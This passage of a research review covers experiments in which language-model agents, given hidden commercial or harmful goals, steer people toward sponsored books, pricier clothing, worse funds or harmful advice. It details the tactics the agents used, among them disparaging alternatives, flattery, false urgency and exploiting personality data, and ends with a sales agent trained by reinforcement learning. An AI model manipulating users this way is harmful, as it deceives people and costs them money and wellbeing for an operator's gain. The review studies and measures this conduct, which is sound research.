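|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
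| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion, labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Persuasion, concealed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chat agent made little difference on its own. The two placement arms differ by 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Instructing the agent to persuade made a large difference. In the persuasion arm, about 61% of people chose a sponsored book (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 65.9%), about 41 points above the 20% baseline. If the agent never put anyone off a sponsored book, it persuaded roughly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else.

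All five models could persuade people to choose sponsored books, but the experiment was too small to show whether some were better at it than others. In the persuasion arm, the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, this 20-point gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

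Under this report's definitions, the agent in the persuasion arm manipulated people because it hid its goal, while the labelled agent steered them openly. People chose the labelled agent's sponsored books almost as often. The difference of 5.7 points was not significant, though the data are compatible with labelling causing anything from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Hiding the goal therefore seems to have contributed little to the effect. Telling the agent to be subtle, as in the concealed arm, halved the effect, from 41 points above the baseline to 21. On these figures, an operator would sell more sponsored books by labelling them than by telling its agent to be subtle.

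The researchers ran the first three arms in January 2026 and the other two in February, which weakens comparisons between labelled and unlabelled readers because the two groups were recruited at different times. However, the researchers recruited both groups in the same way, and a two-week gap probably has little effect on how people choose novels.

### Running down the alternatives

To find out how the agents persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues checked the agents' book descriptions for eleven techniques, six for promoting a book and five for disparaging one. Three language models labelled every description in the persuasion arms, and a technique counted as present only if all three agreed. The labels matched those of two human coders well on a sample of 75 descriptions.

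In the persuasion arm, the agents used superlatives and emotional language in almost all descriptions of sponsored books, 96 percentage points more often than in descriptions of other books. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes more often (a gap of 65 points) and made more claims about a book's reception that nobody could check against the catalogue (43 points). Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

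Caveats and warnings, such as a remark that some readers found the pacing slow, were 55 points more common for the other four books. Flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested were 42 points more common. An agent told to be subtle mostly dropped the flat descriptions, which narrowed that gap to 8 points, but it kept many of the warnings, which were still 38 points more common.

Disparaging the unsponsored books predicted success better than praising the sponsored one. In the statistical model, an agent that hedged about every unsponsored book but never about the sponsored one had a chance of success 20.9 percentage points higher than an agent that treated all five books alike. The corresponding increase was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of the unsponsored books and 11.8 points for tying the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Superlatives had no significant association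 with success.

These figures are associations, because the agents chose their techniques in response to what people wrote. A reader who says she has no genre in mind may be easy to persuade and may also give the agent an opening to criticize four books, which would make hedging look more effective than it is. Someone set on one unsponsored title might draw even more warnings and ignore them all, which would make hedging look less effective than it is.

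The data also allow only a weak comparison with praise, because nearly every sponsored book got superlatives. With hardly any conversations without them, a large effect of praise could have gone undetected. The ranking of the techniques is also uncertain. When the researchers added measures of language, such as description length, to the same model, none of the techniques remained significant after correction, although the estimates for hedging and flat descriptions stayed positive. A direct test would assign some readers to an agent that may only praise and others to one that may only criticise.

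If disparagement does work, it can do so without changing much what the reader wants. A warning about slow pacing changes her beliefs about the book. A flat description may change nothing and leave her without a reason to click, much as the agent did when it left the cheap T-shirt out of its suggestions. Even telling her that a thriller is her sort of thing is a claim about how well the book fits tastes she already has.

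### Conviction or indifference

Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models created "genuine conviction". They base this on the choice between the book and the dollar, where people in the persuasion arms kept their books at least as often as people whom no agent had tried to persuade. If the agent had merely pressured people into clicking on books they did not want, they should have readily swapped them for cash.

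A hypothetical example illustrates how much this test can establish. Three readers would each have chosen the same unsponsored novel, worth $1.20 to each of them, but all three end up with the sponsored one.

The sponsored novel is worth 40 cents to the first reader, who clicks on it to get the agent to stop. When the researchers offer her a dollar for it, she accepts. The second reader also values the novel at 40 cents at first, but the conversation raises this to $1.50, so she keeps the book. The novel was worth $1.15 to the third reader all along. She barely minds which of the two novels she gets, and the agent's attention leads her to choose the sponsored one, which she also keeps.

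The dollar test can identify the reader who gave in to pressure, but it can't distinguish the convinced reader from the indifferent one. If most participants were indifferent, an agent could redirect a majority of choices while changing almost nobody's preferences.

Many participants were probably close to indifferent between the books. The catalogue contained only acclaimed books, and the five on display were the closest matches to the reader's own request. People also didn't value the books highly. In the search placement arm, where no agent argued for any book, two-thirds gave up the book they had chosen for $1, and in a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. If those who took the $1 had chosen their favourite, and no book was worth less than nothing to them, then the best and worst books on display differed in value to them by less than a dollar.

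The low value may have other explanations. The participants were doing paid online tasks, so they may have been unusually keen on cash. Some could probably also have borrowed the same book from a library. Neither explanation would make the choice between two books matter more to them.

Participants' ratings are also consistent with indifference. On a five-point scale, their confidence that the chosen book was a good fit averaged 3.79 in the persuasion arm and 3.85 in the search arm. If the agent had persuaded people to want the sponsored book more than they would have wanted their own pick, confidence might have been higher in the persuasion arm. Participants did rate the experience of shopping with a chat agent more highly than searching.

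The dollar test does contain some evidence that the agents may have made some people value their book more, which would be unexpected if they were purely indifferent. None of the ten comparisons between pairs of arms was significant, and the interval for persuasion against search runs from 4.7 points lower to 13.8 points higher. But across the three persuasion arms combined, 461 of 1,207 people (38.2%) kept their book, compared with 255 of 805 (31.7%) across the two placement arms. This gap of 6.5 points is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. It is only a hint, because nobody planned the comparison in advance and two of the persuasion arms ran in a different month.

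Even then, the extra value could come from a change in beliefs. If the agent tells a reader that critics consider a novel a landmark, she may turn down the dollar because she now thinks the novel is better, even though she still cares about the same qualities in a book.

After participants learned which books had been sponsored, 97 of the 2,012 switched from the book to the dollar and 17 switched the other way. In the persuasion arm, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book gave it up, and 5 others switched to the book. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each persuasion arm, by 3.2 points with chat placement and by an insignificant 1.2 points with search. This narrowed the gap between the pooled persuasion arms and the pooled placement arms from 6.5 points to 3.6.

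Salvi and colleagues emphasise that most people stood by their choice, and attribute the drop to resentment at being manipulated. The drop was as large in the labelled arm as in the others, although participants in that arm had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books. However, the second decision offered only the same book or the same dollar. A participant who realised that the chatbot had talked her out of a better novel could not switch to it, so staying with her choice is weak evidence that she endorsed it.

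After collecting the data, the researchers discovered that they could not deliver the eBooks, so they paid each participant who had kept one its retail price and encouraged them to buy it themselves. This doesn't undermine the choices, since everyone had expected a real book. But many people who had turned down a dollar received about seven dollars instead, and whether they spent the money on the novel would be a good measure of how much they wanted it.

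Several kinds of data could show whether the agent convinced readers that the sponsored book was better or whether they had little preference among the five books. The most direct would be how much each reader would pay for each book, measured before the agent argues for any of them and again afterwards. If indifference explains the result, readers should choose sponsored books mainly when their initial prices were close together, and those prices should barely change.

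Researchers could also offer a swap instead of a dollar. Once a reader has chosen the sponsored novel, they could offer her 10 cents to trade it for the unsponsored one she would otherwise have picked, then 25 cents, then 50. The indifferent reader in the example would trade for 10 cents, while the convinced one would refuse that offer, and researchers could ask her what she believes about both books. They would need to make the same offers to readers who had talked to a neutral agent, because people may be reluctant to give up whatever they have just chosen.

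A change in what she cares about should also affect her choice of other books. If an agent sells her a slow, character-driven novel by making her value character more, she should then pick more character-driven novels from a list of books the agent never mentioned. If the agent only changed her opinion of that novel, her other choices should stay the same.

### Two novels by the same author

In an earlier experiment, described in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Tobias Werner and colleagues asked people in Britain to make a hypothetical choice between buying two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. They picked books of the same genre, with similar ratings and prices, so that few participants would strongly prefer either.

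Each of the 528 participants spent ten minutes chatting about the books with an assistant built on GPT-4. Half got an assistant with secret instructions to promote *Norwegian Wood*, and half got one with secret instructions to promote *Kafka*. Both assistants were told to be subtle, to stress the promoted book's strengths and the other's weaknesses, and to keep to the facts. Participants could win money by answering questions about the plots, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

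Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choice of about 36% of participants. This figure is not comparable to the 41 points in Salvi and colleagues' persuasion arm, because it measures the difference between two agents steering in opposite directions. Measured against a neutral assistant, the two agents' effects would average half that, or 18 points. Werner and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because they thought its result would always fall between the other two. That is likely, but without one we can't tell whether *Kafka* or *Norwegian Wood* was easier to sell.

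Participants also rated their interest in reading each book, and rated a book as 19% more attractive when the assistant had promoted it. These ratings measure preference more directly than choices do. But participants gave them after choosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their choice. They also got most of their information about the books from the assistant, and a person who hears mostly about one book's strengths will believe it is better. Ratings from before the conversation would have helped, and other researchers have since collected them.

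One published conversation comes closer to showing a preference shift than any of the average results. The participant says they like fantasy and crime novels most. Those tastes favour *Kafka on the Shore*, where cats talk and fish fall from the sky, but the assistant is instructed to sell *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic novel about love and loss. The assistant concedes that a fantasy reader might lean toward *Kafka*, then says that "it's always exciting to venture outside our usual genres" and asks whether the participant agrees.

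The reader mentions often reading new things. From then on, the assistant treats this openness as the reader's main taste and praises an "adventurous spirit", which it says makes *Norwegian Wood* a natural choice. The reader says they wouldn't usually read the book but are willing to try it, and finally calls the assistant's argument compelling.

Almost everything the assistant told this reader about the books was accurate, but the standard for comparing them changed from genre, which favoured *Kafka*, to novelty, which favoured *Norwegian Wood*. If the reader really came to give novelty more weight, this is a preference shift in the strict sense, and it took a single question. But the reader had apparently valued novelty all along, and the assistant may only have reminded the reader of this at a convenient moment. It is unknown whether novelty would still matter the next time the reader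 buys a book, but the short-lived shifts that Simon et al. found suggest that it might not.

### When the better option costs money

It is less plausible that shoppers are nearly indifferent between products when the promoted one costs them more. In the experiment that produced the T-shirt chats, Zac and Gal gave 265 participants 15 euros each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. They randomly assigned participants to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or the version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products.

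All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group. People who used the steering version spent the most, over a euro more on average, from money they could otherwise have kept. As an earlier section described, the extra spending didn't get them better ratings. They also found the task harder and reported less trust than the search group, so neither enjoyment nor trust seems to explain the extra spending.

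The extra euro is measured against search, so it combines the effect of the sales instruction with the effect of using a chatbot at all. Ordinary chatbots raised spending without that instruction, which Zac and Gal attribute partly to the products people saw. Amazon's search favours best sellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which tend to be more expensive. In large simulations, a few well-known brands likewise received most of the top recommendations. Shoppers who pay more because they never saw the cheaper shirts haven't changed their preferences.

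This may also explain an apparent conflict with the eBook experiment, where switching from search to chat made almost no difference. Salvi and colleagues gave both interfaces the same catalogue and matching system, and counted how often people chose sponsored books. Zac and Gal let each system bring in its own products and measured how much people spent. A chat window might change little by itself but still lead to higher spending when the model behind it tends to recommend famous brands.

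The second mechanism is wording. The steering version used slightly more positive and emotional language than the others, which might make people want a better shirt or think a particular shirt is better. *The price of advice* attributes the higher spending to this framing together with the exposure to premium brands, and rules out differences in perceived quality, earlier shopping experience and general trust. If perceived quality didn't drive the extra spending, it's less likely that people spent more simply because they believed the more expensive shirts were better. But with about 66 people in each group, the experiment can't show how much of the extra euro came from the wording and how much from the selection of shirts.

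The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues is the clearest evidence that chatbots can steer people even when they are not indifferent between the products. In it, a chatbot steered many people into a fund that was worse in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

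An investor who understood the two funds would have preferred one, so the chatbot did more than sway choices between equally good options. It probably changed investors' beliefs rather than their preferences, since few people want lower returns but many find it hard to tell which fund will provide them. Some investors may also have been unable to tell the funds apart. They would have been as easy to sway as a reader choosing between two equally appealing novels, but the choice would have cost them more.

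### What people noticed

The steering in these experiments was hard to spot, though how hard depends on what participants were asked. Salvi and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books it had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who reported no bias. It was 17.9% in the persuasion arm and 9.5% when the agent was told to be subtle.

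These scores are low mostly because most people noticed no bias. Slightly more than one in five people in the persuasion arm reported bias, compared with about one in nine in the search arm. In the persuasion arm, people who reported bias were usually right about which books were sponsored: on average, 80.1% of the books they named were. In the search arm, the average was 24.4%, barely better than chance, so most of the people who reported bias were probably guessing.

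The figure for the labelled arm is harder to interpret, because only 39.9% reported bias even though the researchers had warned everyone and labelled each promoted book. Some people probably saw the labels but didn't think of them as bias, because shoppers expect disclosed advertisements. This is more likely than most people having missed labels that were in plain sight. Salvi and colleagues offer a related explanation, that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the agent's advice. Asking people which books had carried a label would have shown whether they saw the labels.

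Werner and colleagues asked participants more directly whether the assistant had tried to steer them toward a particular book, and paid for correct answers. About 61% said yes, and 96% of those named the right book. The instructions had already mentioned that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, so the 61% is weaker evidence that people can detect steering on their own, and it is more surprising that the other 39% did not say yes.

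Noticing the steering didn't protect participants much. Those who noticed it still chose the promoted novel more often. The effect looked somewhat larger among those who missed it, but that difference could be chance. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because people who notice a sales pitch may differ from those who don't in how firmly they hold their preferences. Together with the labelled arm of the eBook experiment, which assigned the warning at random, this result makes it doubtful that telling people about a sponsor is enough to protect them.

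Labels can also fail because people don't notice them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested how 179 people responded to chatbots that wove advertisements into their answers. Depending on the version, 67% to 88% noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. In the versions that marked advertisements with a "sponsored" icon, about half said they hadn't noticed the icon.

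After the tasks, 35% of participants said they could tell when a chatbot was showing them an advertisement, and another 35% said they couldn't. The rest said it depended, for example on whether they had asked for a recommendation or whether the product seemed out of place. These answers measure confidence, which may not match people's actual ability to spot advertisements. Participants also reported trusting the version built on GPT-4o more than the one built on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and being more influenced by it. If that pattern continues, advertising woven into responses will become more effective as models improve, even if the advertisements stay the same.

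A language model may be better than shoppers at detecting manipulation. Zac and Gal gave the conversations to a neutral model, which identified manipulative framing with what they call "moderate accuracy". Their article gives no figure for this, so it is unclear how many honest recommendations the model would also flag.

### Conditions the experiments share

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agent its commercial goal. The main exception is the ordinary chatbots that Zac and Gal tested, which raised spending without one. Nobody trained an agent on sales to see whether it would learn to steer users by itself, so the results provide little evidence about the learned incentives that the theory describes. They do show that an operator can make an agent steer users without such training, since a paragraph of instructions more than doubled the rate at which people using a chat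 agent chose sponsored books.

Each participant also shopped only once, usually for around ten minutes, so the agents had no earlier purchases to draw on and no reputation to lose. In a real shop, a customer who regrets buying the premium shirt can return it, ignore the agent next time, or buy elsewhere. She might also come to trust an agent that has given her good advice for months, and follow its recommendations more readily than those of an unfamiliar agent.

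The stakes were also low. The Murakami readers did not pay for anything, most of the eBook readers valued their book at less than a dollar, and the T-shirt shoppers were spending money they had just received. Someone choosing a laptop or a mortgage would presumably compare more carefully. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. Reading a few reviews might have undone some of the effect.

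Other features probably made the agents weaker than commercial ones. The software picked sponsored books at random from the five matches, whereas an advertiser could pay to reach the readers most likely to want its book. A company with years of data and thousands of test conversations could also write better instructions than a few academics did. Overall, the effect in a working shop could be well above or below 41 points.

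None of these experiments established what each person wanted before the agent spoke. They compared groups of people afterward, so a larger or more realistic shop would not be enough to show whether the agent changed anyone's preferences. A reader who chooses the sponsored novel may have changed her mind about it, may have changed what she looks for in a novel, or may never have cared which one she got.

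## Experiments that record preferences before and after the conversation

In a before-and-after experiment, people rate a set of options, talk with an agent, and then rate the same options again. Some talk with an agent that has a hidden goal, while a control group talks with a neutral agent. The induced shift is the average change in ratings in the hidden-goal group minus the average change in the control group.

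The control group is necessary because ratings change even without manipulation. People may change their minds about a T-shirt after thinking for ten minutes or learning facts that any agent would have mentioned, and they rarely give the same number twice. In an experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), people's ratings on a 100-point scale moved up or down by 15.7 points on average, but most of these moves cancelled out, so the net change was only about 3 points.

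With random assignment, researchers can measure an agent's average effect without collecting ratings before the conversation, as in the eBook experiment. But those ratings record how strongly each person favoured one option before the agent argued for another, which helps researchers distinguish people who were persuaded from people who had little preference to begin with.

Even with a control group, a participant whose agent keeps praising the premium shirt may guess that the researchers want her to like it and answer accordingly. The neutral agent gives no such hint, so comparing the groups doesn't remove this effect. The stakes are equally low in both groups, but they may affect one group more than the other. A participant who will never pay for the shirt has little reason to resist a sales pitch, and the neutral agent doesn't make one.

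Subtracting the control group's change doesn't separate changes in preferences from changes in beliefs either. In the worked example, the premium shirt was worth 3 × 5 = 15 euros to the shopper at first. If the agent convinces her that it will last four years, its value to her rises to 4 × 5 = 20 euros. If she instead comes to value a year of wear at 7 euros, it rises to 3 × 7 = 21 euros. Her rating of the premium shirt would rise by about the same amount in both cases. Her rating of the cheap shirt would help distinguish them, because that shirt's value to her would stay at 10 euros in the first case but rise to 14 in the second.

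### Advice on purchases and personal problems

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) used this design with 233 people, half of whom got shopping scenarios and half emotional ones. The shoppers had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a website for buying clothes. Each shopping scenario included a written request with the shopper's needs and budget, and four unbranded options. One option fitted the request, one looked like a scam (with a low price, few reviews and pre-orders only), one had unnecessary features and cost more than the budget, and one was cheap at first but required a subscription.

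The emotional scenarios were about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale, talked with an agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The researchers told the neutral agent to give unbiased help that served the user. They gave the manipulative agent one of the harmful options as a hidden target and promised it 100 points for steering the user to that option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The strategy-equipped agent had the same goal and a list of eleven psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

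Sabour and colleagues treated each person's highest-rated option as their choice. In the shopping scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the strategy-equipped agent and 28.3% with the neutral one. The manipulative agent's rate was about 33 percentage points above the neutral agent's, and the strategy-equipped agent's was about 31 points above it. These differences are the shifts the agents induced. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8% respectively, so the manipulative and strategy-equipped agents each induced a shift of about 29 points.

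The abstract gives different figures for shopping, 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one, which would reduce the induced part to 26.5 points. This section uses the figures in the supplementary tables because they agree with the results text, and because the four possible outcomes for the neutral agent add up to 100% only with the tables' lower figure.

These percentages also count people who moved from one harmful option to another, such as from the apparent scam to the subscription, but the gap is about the same without them. After the conversation, the best option came first or tied for first in about 48% of shopping cases with the neutral agent and 15% with the manipulative one.

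The average ratings show where these changes came from.

| Scenarios | Agent | Best option, before and after | Induced shift | Hidden target, before and after | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Neutral | 6.22 → 7.22 | | 5.53 → 5.74 | |
| Shopping | Manipulative | 6.41 → 5.81 | −1.60 | 5.54 → 7.04 | +1.29 |
| Shopping | Strategy-equipped | 6.49 → 5.15 | −2.34 | 5.89 → 7.55 | +1.45 |
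| Emotional | Neutral | 7.22 → 8.25 | | 6.11 → 5.82 | |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 6.88 → 6.71 | −1.20 | 5.75 → 7.19 | +1.73 |
| Emotional | Strategy-equipped | 7.39 → 7.11 | −1.31 | 5.99 → 6.61 | +0.91 |

Shoppers' ratings of the best option fell by 0.60 points with the manipulative agent and rose by a full point with the "neutral" agent, which gave good advice. Part of the induced shift therefore comes from shoppers missing that advice, and comparing the manipulative agent with no agent might show a smaller effect.

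The ratings also provide evidence that the eBook experiment lacked. Before talking with the manipulative agent, shoppers preferred the best option to the hidden target by 0.87 points on average. Afterwards, they preferred the target by 1.23 points. People who didn't care which product they chose could have gone along with the agent without changing their ratings this much, so the agent probably changed what many shoppers thought of the products. The evidence would be stronger if changing a rating had cost shoppers money, but nobody bought anything.

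It is less clear that the agents changed preferences in the strict sense, though Sabour and colleagues call the scores preference ratings. Participants judged products for an imaginary shopper whose needs the researchers had already written down. A participant who came to favour the expensive tracker may have believed it met those needs better, or decided its extra features were worth going over budget. The second change is closer to a preference shift, but both would raise the tracker's rating.

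The comparisons of percentages and ratings treat each person's answers in the three scenarios as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. However, the effects of both manipulative agents were also strong in a separate model that accounted for repeated answers from the same person.

That model included 27 other characteristics, such as age, personality and trust in AI. In the shopping scenarios, the choices of people with lower self-esteem tended to change more for the worse, but only two of the 54 results across both kinds of scenario were statistically significant, about what chance would produce. People's confidence before the conversation didn't predict how their choices changed. This seems to conflict with the idea that firm preferences are harder to move, but the model combined all three agents, so it did not test whether confident people were better at resisting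 the manipulative ones.

### Why the extra tactics added little

Giving the agent a list of eleven tactics made almost no difference to how often people moved to a harmful option, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough without them. But the agent without the list also received each participant's personality scores, along with instructions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The result therefore shows that a list of tactics adds little to a capable model already instructed to consider a person's vulnerabilities. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

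The strategy-equipped agent most often associated its target with pleasant feelings, doing so in 29.8% of its replies about shopping and 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems. In the shopping replies, it also often steered attention away from drawbacks (23.1%) or presented them as benefits (15.8%), but it made up evidence in only 3.9%. An operator that prohibited only false claims would therefore still allow most of the agent's tactics.

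Most participants called the manipulative agents helpful. In the shopping scenarios, 86.8% called the manipulative agent helpful and 78.9% the strategy-equipped one, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 86% for the manipulative agent, 76% for the strategy-equipped one and 87% for the neutral one. Sabour and colleagues infer that people were largely unaware of the manipulation.

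This is plausible, but a shopper can find an agent helpful while suspecting that it is trying to sell her something. In the shopping scenarios, 13.2% of participants who talked with the manipulative agent mentioned a possible ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% for the strategy-equipped agent and none for the neutral one. The researchers didn't ask about ulterior motives, so the true share who suspected one was probably higher. The tactics may have raised suspicion without making the agent more persuasive, though the difference between 13.2% and 28.9% could be chance.

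### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues tested a wider range of hidden goals with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant picked an everyday question on a topic such as money, work, health or relationships, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed a related statement. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

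Some agents had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering people toward spending and sponsored options, making them dependent on the chatbot, or extracting personal data. Others had a prosocial version of the same goal, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives. Both groups of agents had the same instructions for pursuing their goals. At each turn, the software gave the agent three randomly drawn tactics, such as flattery, claims of scarcity or an appeal to authority, and the agent could use one or none. Neutral agents gave balanced pros and cons.

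Harmful agents moved beliefs about 10 points toward their goal, while prosocial agents had no detectable effect. Beliefs shifted by an average of 1.44 points with neutral agents. If that shift was in the same direction, the harmful agents caused about 8.6 points of the change. This effect is modest compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 22 points. Giving half of the agents a profile of the participant made no significant difference.

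Shen and colleagues also report an average shift of 5.83 points across all agents with hidden goals, both harmful and prosocial. However, the averages for the separate groups imply about 4.2 points, and 5.83 fits only if the sign of the prosocial shifts is reversed. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result for harmful agents.

Shen and colleagues suggest that prosocial agents shifted preferences less than harmful ones because many people already agreed with the prosocial goals, which left them little room to move. Someone who rates "I should look for cheaper options" at 90 can rise by at most 10 points, and may well give a lower number the second time because few ratings are that high. The difference between the agents therefore doesn't show that harmful advice is inherently more persuasive. A fairer test would compare harmful and prosocial agents among people who started equally far from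 the agent's goal.

A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people found that ratings moved by 15.8 points on average, almost the same as with GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that their findings apply to other models. But this average counts movement in either direction and includes people who talked with neutral agents, so it mostly shows that people's ratings are unstable. Only movement toward Gemini's hidden goal would be evidence that it could steer people.

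This experiment was designed to measure shifts in belief, so it asked people how much they believed a statement. It did not record whether anyone spent more or shared more data afterwards, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### From beliefs to actions

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave a rating from 0 to 100, talked with the model for at least five turns, and gave a second rating. The researchers also measured what participants did after the conversation.

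One version of the model, the goal-only agent, had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Another, the cue-using agent, was told to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason, so having a hidden goal doesn't automatically count as manipulation. Under this report's definition, both agents manipulated people because they concealed their goals.

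The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the studies compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. The effects would probably have been larger compared with a neutral agent.

In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to consult a professional adviser and invest a small bonus in the strategy they had chosen. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements. They could also ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The funds, campaign groups and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't know this.

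| Topic | Strengthened an existing view | Reversed a view | Took a step without paying | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both agents beat the cards | Both agents beat the cards | Both agents beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards, the cue-using agent by more | Both agents beat the cards | No significant difference | Both agents beat the cards |
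| Health | The goal-only agent did worse than the cards | The cue-using agent beat the cards and the goal-only agent | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The agents changed beliefs more consistently than actions. Only two of the six behavioural measures, signing a petition and investing the bonus, rose significantly. The investment result is ambiguous, because people invested in the strategy they had settled on, even if the agent had recommended another. The conversation may simply have made them more confident, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest it helped people engage with the technical details.

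In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely than those from other countries to take action or commit money, but less likely to strengthen their existing views. A seller that measured only people's beliefs after a conversation could therefore misjudge how much they would buy.

The cue-using agent was not consistently more effective than the goal-only agent, which supports Sabour and colleagues' finding about added tactics. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the cue-using agent's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of the goal-only agent's, but the two were about equally effective. People moved less toward the agent's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, as with the warnings about unsponsored books.

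The health studies are the most relevant to preferences because choosing between the supplements involved a trade-off with no correct answer. One sleep aid worked quickly but could leave people groggy in the morning, while the other was slower but carried less risk. A person could know all of this and still change how much she minded being groggy. In finance, people judged which division of the money would earn the most, which is a question of fact.

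The agents were least effective in health, but this doesn't show that wants are harder to change than beliefs. The control cards for health, which looked like focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive on this topic, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. An agent could also have changed a participant's rating by changing their beliefs about the risk of side effects.

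### Measuring the shift again later

None of these three studies measured the shift again days later. In each, participants gave their second rating soon after the conversation, and the researchers debriefed them at the end of the session. Salvi and colleagues asked their eBook readers to decide again, but only minutes later and after telling them which books were sponsored.

Debriefing participants makes it difficult to measure the agent's effect later. Sabour and colleagues explained which product was best and why the others were harmful, so a rating a week later would have reflected both the explanation and the agent's influence. If they had waited a week to explain, some people might have acted on harmful advice in the meantime. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying harmless choices, such as which of two novels to read, and debriefing participants only after the later measurement.

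*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the everyday-advice experiment to test warnings during a conversation, describes the belief changes in that experiment as short term. However, the experiment took no later rating, so how long the changes lasted is unknown. Other research suggests that changes in belief may last longer than changes in preference. Shen and colleagues cite work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, while the preference shifts that Simon et al. found had faded within a week. A shopper persuaded to care about durability might therefore stop caring about it but still believe that premium shirts last longer.

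## What adapting to the person adds

Every persuasive agent in the experiments so far could respond to people's replies. When one moved a shopper toward the premium shirt, it may have found the argument that suited her, or it may have used arguments that would have worked just as well on a printed card. The difference matters for supervision because an auditor can review a pitch that every customer gets, but an agent that adapts may write a different pitch for each one.

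Adaptation also differs from personalisation, in which the agent starts the conversation with information about the person, such as her age or past purchases. An agent can do either without the other.

Suppose the shopper tells the agent that 12 euros seems a lot for a T-shirt. The agent infers that price is the obstacle and picks a tactic, such as arguing that the shirt will last. She replies that she only needs it for the gym. This suggests that she cares less about durability and more about sweat, so the agent switches to how well the premium cotton breathes. If she then asks about sizes, the agent can infer that she no longer objects to the price and offer her the shirt.

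In the decision model described earlier, the agent updates its guess about θ, the shopper's hidden state of mind, after every reply. A general-purpose language model can do this without special training, but training can teach it which tactics tend to work after which replies.

### Agents trained to adapt

In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to adapt to customers during sales calls about cars. Their method, Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning, trains the sales agent and a simulated customer together (bilateral) but gives each its own reward (isolated). The agent tries to get the customer to add a company account on the messaging app WeChat, where the selling continues. Both models first imitated about 50,000 real calls, then practised on each other using 3,000 invented customer profiles. The agent's reward depended mostly on how the call ended, and the customer's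 on how realistically it behaved.

For the final test, a different model, GPT-5.5, played 500 new customers. Each customer had scores between 0 and 1 for trust, patience and willingness to hear more about the car. The scores rose or fell with each thing the agent did, and one message could cause several changes.

| What the agent does | Willingness | Trust | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the main question concretely | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
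| Gives evidence the customer can check | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Admits uncertainty and offers to find out | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Asks for the contact without answering | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Uses vague prices, false "lowest price" claims or invented urgency | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Keeps asking after a clear refusal | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

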